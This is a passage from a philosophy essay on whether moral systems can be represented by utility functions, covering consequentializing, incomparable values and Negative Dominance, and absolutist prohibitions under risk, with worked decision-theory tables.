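A single utility function can still produce all the verdicts in Horton's case if we treat "saving the only child you could" and "saving one child and leaving another you could have saved with no further sacrifice" as different outcomes. The second gets a utility of −1, and every other outcome gets 0.

But if this move is legitimate, it is hard to see which moral views it couldn't represent as a ranking of outcomes. A man might think he ought to rescue a Dane rather than a Swede, a Swede rather than a Norwegian, and a Norwegian rather than a Dane. This looks like a violation of transitivity, but he can reply that rescuing a Dane instead of a Swede is a different outcome from rescuing a Dane instead of a Norwegian, and give the first a utility of 1 and the second 0. The same method works for almost any pattern of choice. If the description of each outcome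 includes the options that were available (and the lottery that produced it, if there is risk), we can assign 1 to the outcomes of permissible options and 0 to the rest, and the permissible options will maximise expected utility. The only exceptions are dilemmas in which no option is permissible, because some option always has the highest score.

The LessWrong post *Morality is not about willpower* treats a utility function as a model of what someone does, which we can fit as closely as we like "by adding parameters". Such a model may be useful for prediction. But if every possible pattern of verdicts fits some utility function, we learn nothing about morality from the claim that a moral system must have one.

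Brown's conditions avoid triviality because he assumes that the same worlds can appear on any menu, even in choices nobody could face, such as a choice never to have existed. He admits that restricting the theory to realistic choices might allow another way to consequentialize. Under that restriction, for example, a world in which you leave a child you could have saved can appear only on a menu that includes saving that child.

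Broome proposes a principled limit in *Weighing Goods*. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. The man's rescues fail this test, because the nationality of the person he doesn't rescue gives him no reason to value rescuing a Dane more or less. So he has to treat each rescue as the same outcome wherever it occurs, and his ranking really is circular. Leaving a child to die for no reason, on the other hand, is clearly something that can justify a preference, so Broome's rule allows us to separate the outcomes in Horton's case. (Defenders of independence make the same move in cases about fairness.)

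This seems to me the best answer to the triviality objection, but it means that nobody can apply the axioms without first making moral judgments. A satisficer will say that producing 80 units when one could have produced 120 is a different outcome from producing 80 when one could have produced at most 100, because falling too far short of what one could have done is what makes an act wrong. A utilitarian will say the outcomes are the same, because the welfare is the same. The satisficer's system can have a utility function if the satisficer is right about this, but it violates an axiom if the utilitarian is right. The charge of inconsistency therefore depends on the moral question that divides them, so it can't be used as neutral evidence against the satisficer.

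Finer outcomes also bring back Wedgwood's difficulty about the army and the church. The system would have to rank "leaving a child you could have saved" against "doing nothing" as the only two options, a choice that could never arise. Risk raises the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a deontologist, someone who thinks acts can be wrong for reasons other than their results, may think reckless driving that luckily hurts nobody is morally different from driving that was safe all along. If so, the outcome "nobody is hurt, after a reckless drive" can't occur in a lottery without danger. One can still ask how bad such an outcome is compared with others, as Brown does with choices never to have existed, but the answers will be more speculative than verdicts on choices people actually face.

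### A ranking without consequentialism

Even when the rewriting works, it may not show that the original theory was consequentialist. Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, holds both that consequentialism is false and that moral action maximises subjective value, the value function that represents the agent's preferences. He imagines someone who can choose among three acts and knows for certain what each will result in. Stealing leads to the result the person most prefers, but they rank an honest act above stealing because stealing is wrong. Their ranking of results and their ranking of acts are both transitive, but the two differ.

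Standard decision theory cannot represent this person, because it identifies an act with the probabilities of its results. Nida-Rümelin thinks this is a defect in the theory, not the person. He points out that Savage's version separates acts from consequences, while Jeffrey's doesn't, so "I steal" can have a value of its own in Jeffrey's version.

A consequentializer would count the theft as part of the outcome, so that the person no longer prefers that outcome. Both descriptions lead to the same choices, and Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, thinks the usual opposition between deontology and consequentialism is a mistake. Earlier critics such as W. D. Ross would have replied that this gets the explanation backwards, since if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking it was wrong. Dietrich and List (2017) point out in *What matters and how it matters*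 that, in general, a theory's verdicts about what is right don't settle which theory it is. One could even restate utilitarianism in Kantian terms by claiming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness.

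## Completeness and values that cannot be compared

Completeness requires a moral system to rank every pair of options. A system that ranks options by choiceworthiness may not meet this requirement, because some options serve such different values that a careful person concludes that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. If that conclusion is ever right, no single utility function can represent the system, because a utility function assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

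### The small-improvement argument

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) imagine a woman named Patricia who is deciding whether to become an artist or a banker. As an artist she would have an unlimited creative outlet and no boss, while as a banker she would have financial stability and regular trips abroad. Suppose she knows every detail of how each life would go, and neither seems better. If the two lives were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to the artist's salary would improve that life and so make it better than the banker's. But the improved life doesn't seem better than the banker's, since $1,000 is too little to settle the matter. So the two original lives were not equally good.

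This is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's 1986 version, about careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and notes that in 1954 Savage hinted at a similar possibility for preferences.

The same thing seems to happen with moral choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. If neither option is morally better, a slightly safer route to Britain would make leaving better than it was without making it better than staying.

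### Incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance

Raz holds that the two options in such cases are incomparable, and that there is nothing more to say about how they rank. Ruth Chang holds that they can be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She describes a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, which starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along a single dimension can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. This looks a lot like the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into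 something else, and anyone who distrusts the reasoning about heaps should also distrust Chang's argument.

Parity may affect whether a choice between the careers can be justified, but completeness still fails if they are on a par, because neither is at least as good as the other, as on Raz's view.

Broome explains this by the vagueness of "better". In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he keeps the student's option of staying fixed and varies the option of leaving. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy and the student would contribute a lot, and staying is definitely better if the journey is very dangerous and likely to fail. In between, "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. There are many ways to make the word precise, and each gives a definite verdict, but its meaning doesn't single out any one of them.

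Broome once had a quick argument that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of gap. It relied on his "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers any large country to any country that isn't large for his holidays, and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might count as better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which would require France to be definitely large.

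Broome also argues that a small improvement should count for something even when it doesn't settle which option is better. A safer journey should make leaving more nearly better than staying. Vagueness explains this, because with the safer journey, leaving is better than staying on more of the ways to make "better" precise. It is harder to see what the improvement changes if leaving is definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to staying both before and after it. This is a reason to think that many gaps are vague, but Broome admits that one could add degrees in some other way. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), doubts that vagueness rules out genuine gaps and offers a model that allows both.

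The small-improvement argument can't decide between these views. Espinoza (2008) points out in *The small improvement argument* that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparisons produce.

It may also be that one career is better and Patricia can't tell which. More information wouldn't help, because the example stipulates that she already knows how each life would go. Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, and they can say the same about "better". On that view the true ranking is complete. But an idealised person's moral system consists of what they have concluded, so it can still have gaps where they can't discover the true ranking.

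Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, defend completeness on linguistic grounds. They argue that every comparative in natural language, including "better", obeys a principle they call Comparability: if two things can have the property at all, one has it at least as much as the other. They think we need this principle to explain why several patterns of inference seem obviously valid. If they are right, "neither is better and they aren't equal" comes close to a contradiction, and completeness is part of the meaning of "better", as Broome thinks transitivity is. Patricia would then know that one career is at least as good as the other, but she would still have no grounds for saying which.

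### A set of utility functions

Economists have long doubted completeness. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory, and that it is hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes him and lists a large body of later work, including a 2004 paper by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, that drops completeness and keeps axioms such as independence. The usual result replaces the single utility function with a set of them. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on *every* function in the set. It is better if its expected utility is also higher on at least one.

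Two functions are enough for Patricia. Write a for the artist's life, b for the banker's and a⁺ for the artist's life with the extra $1,000:

| Life | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a⁺ | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| b | 1 | 2 |

The artist's life has more utility on u₁ and the banker's has more on u₂, so neither is at least as good as the other. The improved artist's life is better than the original on both functions, but it still has less utility than the banker's life on u₂. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement would make the lives comparable, because one worth more than 1 on both functions would make the artist's life better than the banker's.

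A ranking with gaps of this kind is still transitive and obeys independence, so a person who ranks things this way has not abandoned expected utility. Rabinowicz similarly notes that we can't represent incommensurable things with one number each, but we might be able to with lists of numbers. Here the artist's life would get (2, 1) and the banker's (1, 2).

Vagueness leads to the same mathematics. If each way of making "better" precise gives a ranking that obeys the four axioms, then each ranking has its own utility function, and "definitely better" means better on all of them. But Broome thinks one of the careers a and b is at least as good as the other, although it isn't definite which, while Raz thinks neither is at least as good as the other.

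Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, point out that people may be unable to rank options simply because they lack information about them. A charity worker who doesn't know whether a well or a clinic would save more lives may have no ranking of the two projects, but her values might settle it once she had the facts. Such a gap is not evidence about the form of her moral system. But the gap between a and b remains even when the outcomes are fully described and the probabilities are known.

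A set of functions also doesn't determine what someone may do when options can't be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standards. The first justifies a choice only if the option is at least as good as every alternative, so Patricia can't justify either career. The second, which Amartya Sen calls maximisation, requires only that no alternative is better, so she can justify either one. Sen's standard seems more sensible, but it can be surprisingly permissive. Suppose Patricia could also become a teacher, with a utility of 1.2 on both functions. She may choose teaching because neither of the original careers is better on both functions, even though on each function some other career has more utility.

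### Two people and a coin

Tarsney and colleagues think that incomparability leads to a much more serious problem once chance and more than one person are involved. Suppose that a fair coin will decide the lives of Patricia and another person, Paul, and that we must choose between two lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1: Patricia | a | b |
| Lottery 1: Paul | b | a |
| Lottery 2: Patricia | a⁺ | b |
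| Lottery 2: Paul | a⁺ | b |

Lottery 1 guarantees one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 gives us two slightly better-paid artists or two bankers.

There is a strong case that Lottery 2 is better. Under Lottery 1 each of them has an even chance of a or b. Under Lottery 2 each has an even chance of a⁺ or b, and a⁺ is better than a. The general principle is one that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good:

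- Personal Good: Suppose everyone has the same chance of existing under two lotteries. If one lottery gives each person at least as great a chance of a life at least as good as any given life, and gives someone a greater chance of a life at least as good as some life, then it is better overall.

This is a cautious form of ex ante Pareto, the principle that a lottery better for some people and worse for none is better overall. It applies only when a lottery improves a person's prospects under any reasonable attitude to risk, so no one has to settle which attitude is right.

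There is also a strong case that Lottery 2 is *not* better. If a and b are incomparable, it is hard to see how two artists could be better or worse than one artist and one banker. A small raise wouldn't change that, and neither would replacing both artists with bankers. So however the coin lands, and whichever outcomes we compare, no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Tarsney and colleagues state the relevant principle in roughly these terms:

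- Negative Dominance: One lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

The thought behind it is that we end up with one of a lottery's outcomes, never with the lottery itself. If no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, it is puzzling how we could be required to choose Lottery 2.

The two functions show how both arguments can seem right. Suppose that an outcome's utility is the sum of the utilities of the two lives:

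| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, heads or tails | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery 2, heads | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Lottery 2, tails | 2 | 4 |
| Expected utility of Lottery 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Lottery 2 has an expected value of 3.1 on both functions, compared with 3 for Lottery 1, so the set ranks Lottery 2 higher, in line with Personal Good. But each outcome of Lottery 2 scores above 3 on one function and below 3 on the other, so no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. The set of functions therefore violates Negative Dominance.

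To avoid cycles, we have to require that a better outcome be at least as good for everyone, not merely worse for nobody. Suppose instead that an outcome is better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Two better-paid artists would then be better than one artist and one banker, rather than incomparable, because the change is better for Patricia and, since a⁺ and b are incomparable, not worse for Paul. But this rule also produces a cycle. Let a⁻ and b⁻ be slightly worse versions of a and b, and list Patricia's life before Paul's. Among the outcomes (a, a⁻), (a⁻, b), (b, b⁻) and (b⁻, a), the rule makes each of the first three better than the one after it, and the last better than the first.

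Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to other gaps. The lives could be those of whole groups, and the gap could arise because there is no precise exchange rate between total welfare and equality. Or b could stand for never existing, in which case the argument would count against views on which adding a person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

They also argue that if all outcomes can be ranked, so can all lotteries, at least those with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. They first divide each lottery into equally likely cases and replace the outcome in each case with an equally good one that involves entirely different people. They then move all these people into a single case and leave the others empty. Nobody's chances have changed, so by Personal Good the lottery is exactly as good as before. Comparing two lotteries now only requires comparing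 two outcomes with very large populations. The argument needs further assumptions, including transitivity and the assumption that any sufficiently large group of people could realise any given level of value. The result matters here because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires completeness for lotteries as well as outcomes.

### Giving up Negative Dominance

Someone who thinks some lives are incomparable must give up Personal Good or Negative Dominance, unless they reject one of the argument's more modest assumptions. Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it is based only on each person's own chances and leaves out inequality in the final result. But Tarsney and colleagues note that this objection has no obvious connection with incomparability, and that giving up Negative Dominance is the more natural response.

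Negative Dominance is weaker than a principle in an earlier puzzle by Caspar Hare. Suppose A and B are on a par. One option gives you a slightly sweetened A if a coin lands heads and a slightly sweetened B if it lands tails. The other gives you plain B on heads and plain A on tails. The sweetened option isn't better on either result, because a sweetened A isn't better than B and a sweetened B isn't better than A. But it gives you even chances of the two sweetened prizes instead of even chances of the plain ones, and Hare concludes that you should "take the sugar". To agree with him, we only have to stop comparing the options one coin result at a time. Negative Dominance is compatible with his advice, because a sweetened A is better than a plain A, which is a possible outcome of the other option. In the case of Patricia and Paul, no such pair of outcomes exists, so the case is still a problem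 for people who agree with Hare.

The best reply to that problem relies on a subtler principle. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way to complete the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 passes this test, though it isn't settled which of its outcomes is better. On u₁ its heads outcome is better than anything in Lottery 1 (4.2 against 3), and on u₂ its tails outcome is (4 against 3).

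If gaps in the ranking are vagueness, this reply is convincing. Insisting on one outcome that is definitely better would be like refusing to believe that a prize is in one of two boxes until someone says which. On Raz's view, it is less clear why we should care about ways to complete the ranking, since he thinks all of them are wrong about a and b. His defenders can still say that what matters is how things go for each person, and that an outcome's overall value only summarizes this. A principle based only on such summaries could fail to reflect that Lottery 2 improves everyone's prospects.

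We also have an independent reason to doubt that both principles hold without exception. Tarsney and colleagues describe an infinite case in which the principles conflict even though total welfare ranks every outcome. We add groups of one person, two, four, eight and so on, and after each addition there is a one-in-three chance that we stop. In one lottery, the last group added has lives worth −1 each and everyone before them has lives worth +1. Each group is larger by one than all the earlier groups together, so the total is always −1. Yet each person who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life. The other lottery reverses the signs, so the total is always +1 and each person's chance of a good life is only one in three. Personal Good favours the lottery that is certain to have a negative total, but a total utilitarian who accepts Negative Dominance can't agree. So at least one of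 the principles must have exceptions, whatever we think about Patricia's careers. The case also limits the subtler principle, which conflicts with Personal Good here too.

There are real reasons to keep Negative Dominance. It is intuitive, and several philosophers who believe in gaps have built their accounts of risky choice on the stronger principle that Hare rejects. But giving up Negative Dominance still seems better than accepting that $1,000 must settle Patricia's choice of career if the two lives are otherwise so finely balanced.

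### The conflict with independence

Lederman reaches a related result about one person's ranking, without any appeal to what is good for different people. His example uses apples and oranges, but welfare and beauty fit the woman who must choose between a hospital and a cathedral. Suppose she thinks more of each is better and has no ranking when one goes up and the other goes down. Suppose also that she is neutral about risk when only one of them varies. Write (welfare, beauty) for changes from how things are now. Then:

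1. An even chance of (2, 0) or (−2, 0) is exactly as good as no change, and so is an even chance of (0, 2) or (0, −2).
2. By independence, an equal chance of all four is also exactly as good as no change.
3. Replace (−2, 0) with (−2, 2), and (0, −2) with (2, −2). Each replacement adds beauty or welfare and takes nothing away, so the new lottery is better than no change.
4. The new lottery contains an even chance of (0, 2) or (−2, 2), which is exactly as good as (−1, 2). It also contains an even chance of (2, 0) or (2, −2), which is exactly as good as (2, −1).
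5. By independence again, an even chance of (−1, 2) or (2, −1) is better than no change.

But she ranks neither (−1, 2) nor (2, −1) above no change, since each is a gain in one value and a loss in the other. Negative Dominance then implies that the lottery isn't better than no change. So she can't keep both independence and Negative Dominance if she has these gaps in her ranking.

The argument does not need the full assumption that she never ranks trade-offs. Lederman shows that the conflict remains if she accepts very favourable trades, such as a large gain in welfare for a small loss of beauty, as long as there are some trades in each direction that she does not rank. It also remains if she is cautious about risks to welfare or beauty, provided that every gamble involving only one of them is exactly as good as some guaranteed amount of it.

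A set of utility functions satisfies independence but not Negative Dominance. Lederman proves that a fairly strong theory with Negative Dominance and only a weakened form of independence is consistent. In this theory, a person values a lottery at its average amounts of welfare and beauty only when all its outcomes are comparable with one another. The theory is less tidy than a set of functions, and Lederman hasn't found a simple formula for it. He also says that its violations of independence need a new justification, because the usual explanations in terms of caution about risk don't apply. Still, someone who gives up completeness isn't forced to adopt a set of utility functions. That conclusion also requires independence, which the gaps in their ranking may give them a reason to doubt.

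### Whether a finished system can have gaps

Some gaps in a person's ranking of options show that their moral thinking is unfinished. They may never have considered a pair of options, or may not yet have decided how much weight to give two values. It is harder to explain a gap this way when someone has all the facts, has heard the arguments, and concludes that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal.

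That person could always fill the gap by choosing a single function. Patricia might average u₁ and u₂, which gives 1.5 to both careers. But then the extra $1,000 raises the artist's life to 1.6 and settles the choice, which she denied on reflection. If she gives more weight to u₁ instead, the artist's life comes out better, and she denied that too. Every way to complete her ranking adds a verdict she has considered and rejected, so the completed ranking would represent her values less accurately.

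Raz thinks that filling some gaps would destroy the value involved. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you might feel indignant at the suggestion that money and your spouse's company are comparable at all. Raz holds that refusing to compare them is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He doesn't think that people who accept such an offer act against reason, so he isn't claiming that companionship is worth more than any amount of money. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That seems right, but a person's finished moral system could include commitments of this kind.

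One might reply that gaps leave people without guidance when they need it. Elizabeth Anderson argues that there is often no good reason to compare two goods overall, and that someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what she owes to each of them. Chang answers that people sometimes have to compare goods that Anderson would rather leave uncompared. Even so, the need to choose doesn't show that one option is at least as good as the other. Someone who accepts Sen's standard can take either career and act well. (A series of such choices might leave them with something worse than they could have kept, which is a reason to worry about money pumps.)

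So unless Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", a moral system can leave some pairs of options unranked without contradicting itself, and a gap that remains after full information and careful reflection doesn't by itself show that the system is unfinished. No single utility function can reproduce such a system's whole ranking. At best a set of utility functions can, and that depends on continuity and independence.

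## Continuity and absolute prohibitions

A ranking with no gaps may still have no utility function if it treats certain acts as wrong however much good they would do. Kant held that one must always keep one's promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they didn't commit. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that such views give one value lexical priority over others, so no amount of a lesser value can outweigh it. Some views about what is good also involve lexical priority. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

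Many people would say that one should inflict any number of mild headaches rather than kill an innocent person. Suppose each headache counts for −1 and a killing for −1,000,000. Then 1,000,001 headaches are worse than a killing. If every headache counts the same, enough of them will outweigh any finite number assigned to a killing, so a killing must be infinitely worse than a headache. A one-in-a-billion chance of something infinitely worse is still infinitely worse, so preventing any number of headaches would not justify even the smallest chance of killing someone.

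This breaks continuity, as did the doctor who would take no risk of death to get a cure instead of relief. No lottery between curing everyone's headache and killing someone is exactly as good as leaving things as they are, because any chance of the killing makes it worse, and without that chance it is simply better. (The argument assumes that every headache counts the same. An absolutist can deny this, at a price.)

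### Utilities with two components

Infinite numbers make poor utilities because they can hide differences in risk. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor obviously ought to give the third. But if death has a utility of minus infinity, all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity and therefore rank equally.

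Giving each outcome a list of numbers in order of importance works better. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a ranking of lotteries over finitely many outcomes obeys completeness, transitivity and independence, it can be represented by lists of expected utilities, even without continuity. We compare these lists as we compare words in a dictionary, using a later entry only when all the earlier ones tie.

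Suppose the first number is −1 if you kill an innocent person and 0 if you don't, and the second measures benefits. A friend wants a lift to the airport, and you can drive at normal speed, drive slowly or stay at home:

| Option | Chance of killing | Benefit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 1 in 10 million | 20 | (−0.0000001, 20) |
| Drive slowly | 1 in 20 million | 15 | (−0.00000005, 15) |
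| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Staying at home ranks first, then driving slowly, then driving normally. The benefits don't affect this ranking, because no two options tie on the first number. The same method ranks the three medicines correctly, since −0.00000001 is higher than −0.01 or −0.2.

Each component is an ordinary expectation, so this ranking satisfies independence as well as completeness and transitivity. But no function that assigns each lottery a single number can represent it, even if the numbers only have to preserve the order. For every chance of killing between 0 and 1, the function would have to assign one number to that chance with no benefit and a higher number to the same chance with a benefit of 20. The intervals between these pairs of numbers can't overlap, because a lower chance of killing always ranks higher. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction,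 which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

### The problem of risk

Most people think it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. The two-component system ranks staying at home above driving, even if the friend is a surgeon on her way to save a thousand lives. Two options hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of killing, so someone with this system would almost never consider anything except minimising that chance.

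Huemer shows that the same thing happens when the higher value is something to promote. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if we train them and pay them to try. On Parfit's view, if any such chance takes priority, all charitable money should go to art rather than to people whose lives are barely worth living.

If the ban instead applied only to acts that are certain to kill, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

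Some absolutists would say that they forbid only *intentional* killing, and that a driver knows he doesn't intend to kill anyone. Huemer replies that we sometimes want to harm a person intentionally without being certain whether they are innocent. A court that imprisons a defendant intends to punish him, and there is always some chance that he is innocent. If the court must be certain, it can never punish anyone, so the absolutist still has to say how much risk is acceptable.

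### Two Skiers

The natural compromise is a limit. An act is forbidden if its chance of killing an innocent person is above, say, 10 per cent, and below the limit a large enough benefit can justify it. The figure is arbitrary, but that is a minor problem compared with what happens when risks add up. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral theories and Uncertainty*, give the standard case. (This is the Jackson who invented Jill and her three drugs, writing with Michael Smith.)

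Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier first. You accept that you may kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but never someone who endangers them innocently. You can't tell which kind of skier these are. Suppose each has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is under the limit, so you may take it. But the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is

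1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.1164

or about 11.6 per cent, so you may not shoot both.

If each shot is judged separately, the rule allows both. But it forbids a single shot that would hit both skiers, because that act would carry a risk of 11.6 per cent. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

Alternatively, firing the first shot might use up the risk you are allowed, so that the second becomes wrong. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.01 per cent. Even then, if the chance were just under 0.01 per cent each time, the risk of having punished at least one innocent person would pass the limit after about 1,050 convictions, and the courts would have to stop convicting. If each person instead counts only the risks they have taken themselves, a juror who has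 served before might need stronger evidence than a first-time juror on the same case.

### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the limit should apply to each person whose rights are at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it doesn't matter how likely you are to wrong *someone*, as long as no particular person faces too high a risk. Each skier faces a 6 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts can also keep operating, since no defendant faces more than a tiny risk.

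Huemer answers that the problem returns when both risks fall on the same person. Two independent risks of 6 per cent to one man add up to 11.6 per cent for him. He also has a more damaging case. Joe is a soldier in a just war and can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
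- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent and a 90 per cent chance that they are all combatants.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which will kill a million innocent people.

Shooting the brother is obviously the least bad option. But the rule forbids it because it exposes one man to a risk of more than 10 per cent, and allows firing the missile because that exposes each inhabitant of the ten cities to a risk of exactly 10 per cent. If Joe had to choose between the two, the rule would require him to fire the missile.

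A defender could add a second limit, on the total risk of wronging anyone. That would rule out the missile, but it would also bring back the problem with the two skiers.

### Limits and independence

A system with a limit also breaks independence. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023), which argues for building absolute constraints into AI systems, gives an example in which a man named Ronnie is pointing a revolver at a woman named Amber. Exactly one of the revolver's 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. If any other chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger.

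The risk of killing Amber is 1 per cent, which is under the limit, so if enough lives are at stake, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. Yet if he knew the chamber was loaded, he ought not to, because no number of lives justifies a certain killing. He also ought not to if he knew it was empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. Independence implies that if not pulling the trigger is better whether the chamber is loaded or empty, it is also better when he doesn't know which.

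Barrington accepts the violation and thinks Ronnie's uncertainty explains it well. On this account, the uncertainty makes the risk small enough to lift the ban but still leaves him a reason to pull the trigger. This explanation is less convincing because pulling the trigger can help anyone only by killing Amber. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify killing her should hardly change their mind because they don't know which chamber is loaded.

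Barrington's own proposal keeps the two components but rounds the first, the expected number of wrongful killings. If we round to the nearest 0.2, the 0.06 risk from shooting one skier becomes zero, and the choice depends on the benefits. He prefers this to treating every small enough probability as zero, which would treat a tiny chance of killing one person the same as an equal chance of killing a billion. But shooting both skiers gives an expected 0.12 wrongful killings, which rounds to 0.2. To deal with a large risk split into many small ones, he suggests rounding more finely once a person has already taken some risk. What a person may do now would then depend on the risks they have already taken, which was the difficulty with the jurors.

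### How a cap on benefits imitates a ban

All these systems tried to limit the effects of a value that no quantity of benefits could outweigh. Another approach is to limit the total value of the benefits. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends absolutism this way, using orthodox expected utility theory, and Black (2020) takes a similar approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's explanation, each further benefit adds less value than the one before, so that their sum never exceeds some limit, and the badness of a killing outweighs even that limit.

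In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person therefore has a total value of at most −900, however many lives it saves, so it is always wrong. A 10 per cent chance of killing has a value of −100, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk below 10 per cent.

To see how this works, let saving n lives have a utility of 100n/(n + 100), and suppose we simply add this to the −1,000 for a killing:

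| Lives saved for certain | Utility | Risk of killing that exactly cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.099% |
| 100 | 50 | 5% |
| 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 9,900 | 99 | 9.9% |

If driving your friend to the airport adds 0.001 units of utility, you may do it, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone lowers expected utility by only 0.0001. Ronnie may not pull the trigger, because killing Amber would subtract 1,000 units and add less than 100, and frightening her would add nothing. These verdicts are plausible, and the system satisfies all four axioms.

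A ban on certain killings doesn't settle what to do about risks. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, argues that critics of absolutism have overlooked this, and that decision theory can represent the same absolutist theory in several ways. Similarly, finite utilities could represent the view that any number of headaches is better than a death. Martin Smith considers a scale on which one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on, approaching −2 without reaching it, while a death has −2.

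An absolutist might think that 10 per cent is far too much. If we change the value of a killing to −1,000,000, even the greatest benefit justifies only a risk below 0.01 per cent. But lowering the value also makes the ban stricter for small benefits. The one-in-ten-million risk on the way to the airport now has an expected value of −0.1, which outweighs the benefit of the lift, so the drive is ruled out.

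### The price of a cap

Smith objects that such a system values some people's wellbeing more than others'. On his scale, the first person's headache counts twice as much as the second person's and four times as much as the third's. This inequality is worse when lives are at stake.

Suppose each avalanche would kill 200 people instead of ten. Shooting one skier saves 200 lives, worth 66.7, and carries a 6 per cent chance of a wrongful killing, which counts 60 against it, so you should do it. Shooting both saves 400 lives, but these are worth only 80, with 120 against. You should therefore shoot one skier and let the other 200 people die. That would be hard to justify to the second group, whose lives don't count for enough because you have already saved so many others. It doesn't violate Huemer's principle that two acts are permissible together if each is permissible *whether or not* you do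 the other, because each shot is permissible only if you don't take the other.

If the cap applies to how much good there is in the world, people saved by others count towards it, so what you ought to do can depend on what happened long ago and far away. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) make this objection in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, and also object to the extreme caution that a cap requires. On the scale above, saving 99,900 lives for certain is worth 99.9. A 99.9 per cent chance of saving a billion lives, or any other number, is worth slightly less, so you ought to turn it down. If there is also a limit on how much bad outcomes can count, you become reckless near that limit, because further losses hardly matter.

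A cap can also conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose 400 people are in danger. You can save 100 of them, chosen at random, or take a 30 per cent chance of saving everyone. The second option is better for each person, because it raises their chance of survival from 25 to 30 per cent. But with the cap, the first option is worth 50 and the second only 0.3 × 80 = 24. Some people will think it is right to make sure of saving someone, even though this goes against the interests of everyone involved.

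### The price of having no cap

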